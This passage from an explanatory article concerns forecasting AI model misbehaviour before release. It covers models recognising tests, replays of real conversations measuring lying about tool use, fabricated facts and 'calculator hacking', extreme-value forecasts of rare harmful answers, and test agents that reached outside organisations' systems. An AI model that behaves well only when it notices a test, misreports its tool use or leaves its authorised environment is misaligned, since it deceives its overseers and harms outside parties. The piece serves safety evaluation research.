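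The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner. But the monitoring would have to handle the problems seen with the sepsis model: hospitals use different thresholds, definitions are disputed, and doctors' reactions change the data. Someone would also have to do the monitoring. In August 2025, over 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the sepsis model, four years after the Michigan results. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

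### Why prepared tests can mislead for language models

A developer might require that no more than 1 in 1,000 of a language model's replies falsely claim that it used a tool, such as a web search. The developer could write test questions and count the false claims. But test questions usually concentrate on difficult cases, so the result doesn't give the rate in ordinary use.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from prepared tests as tests, but only 5% of those from real users. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

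A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such remarks appeared in 27% of one set of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.02% of real conversations. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave with users.

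Users differ from most other parts of a system's environment because they learn. Some look for wording that makes a language model break its rules, and they can share what they find. The failure rate can then rise suddenly even though the model hasn't changed. This violates one of Schäbe and Braband's conditions for proven-in-use arguments, which is that the environment's effects must be random and stay the same over time.

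Developers also cannot rely on complaints to find failures. OpenAI reports that AI judges reviewing conversations found some problems that users described, some that showed only in a change of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive. For example, a user who believes an invented fact has no reason to report it. But an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, as a labelling model can in autonomous driving.

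### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid recognisable tests by replaying real conversations with a model that OpenAI had not yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another AI model to count each type of misbehaviour in those replies.
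5. After release, count again in the new model's real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts below are for GPT-5.4. The team revised them after the model's release but before looking at the real outcomes.

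| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Content on violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

With a limit of 100 in 100,000 for lying about tools, the forecast would have correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would fail. Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. With a limit of 20 in 100,000 for this behavior, the forecast would have wrongly predicted a pass, because the real rate was 21 times the forecast rate.

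Over three releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. When smaller changes were included, the replays got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16. A developer can't know before release which changes will be large, so 20 out of 27 is the better guide to how far to trust a new forecast.

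Williams and colleagues had also predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next, but the results did not support this. The replays were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. Still, a developer who relies on a forecast of no change can never learn from it that a new model is worse.

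Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. The team found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. This resembles the reality gap in driving simulation, and engineers may be able to close much of it. However, the same AI model counted the misbehaviour before and after release, so it could have missed the same failures both times.

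Outside researchers don't have access to private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could be used instead. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but not for deciding whether a system meets a numerical limit.

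Replays also miss rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They had designed the search to detect kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming it would find any that occurred at least ten times. In a service that gives a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 29,000 times a day.

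### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate the risk from behaviour that never appears in the test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses once may still get a harmful answer in 1 attempt out of 1,000. They call the chance that a question gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability, $p$. Testers can measure it by asking the question many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the model's word probabilities.

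They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of questions with a score above $\psi$. To forecast the most dangerous of $n$ questions, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$. Like the crash forecasts from near misses, the method relies on extreme value theory, but here the researchers assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it.

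Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions. The most dangerous question has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth most dangerous has one of 1 in 100,000. Asking each question once would almost certainly have shown no failure. For simplicity, the line below goes through only those two points.

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
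| 100 | 1 in 100,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 12 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 (forecast) |

The logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor, here 0.6, each time the number of questions grows tenfold. So even if a test finds no failures, the developer could still use it to predict that somebody will eventually ask a question that often gets a harmful answer.

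Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. However, the average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that a large relative error made little practical difference.

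In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers asked each question 100 to 500 times and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. The average forecast error was only a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the most dangerous question would get such an answer in more than half of attempts.

These results are promising for a developer who wants an early warning, but they are weaker support for a claim that a model meets a strict limit. The larger sets of questions came from the same source as the test questions and were at most about a thousand times as big. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's answers. The method can predict how much the risk grows when more people ask similar questions, but not when someone invents a new kind of question.

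### When a test reaches real systems

Many language models now work as agents that run programs, change files and send requests over networks. In 2026, some tests of AI agents reached outside organisations' real computer systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such cases. Like pedestrians near a road test, those organisations had not agreed to take part.

A developer has to treat a test's isolation from outside systems as a separate safety requirement, and have someone other than the test's designers check it before the agent starts. People also need to monitor what the agent does outside its assigned task and be able to stop it at once. If the agent does reach an outside system, the developer should record this as a failure of the requirement to stay within authorised limits, even if the test was about something else or a fault in the set-up let the agent out.

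Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees. A judge model was then used to distinguish real records from simulated ones. With a basic imitation, it picked the simulated record as the real one only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

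The judge and the imitating model were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. Read-only access still connects the agent to real systems, so a developer has to verify that the agent can't use it to change anything. Developers should test in live environments only after such simulations, with narrow permissions and human approval for any irreversible action.
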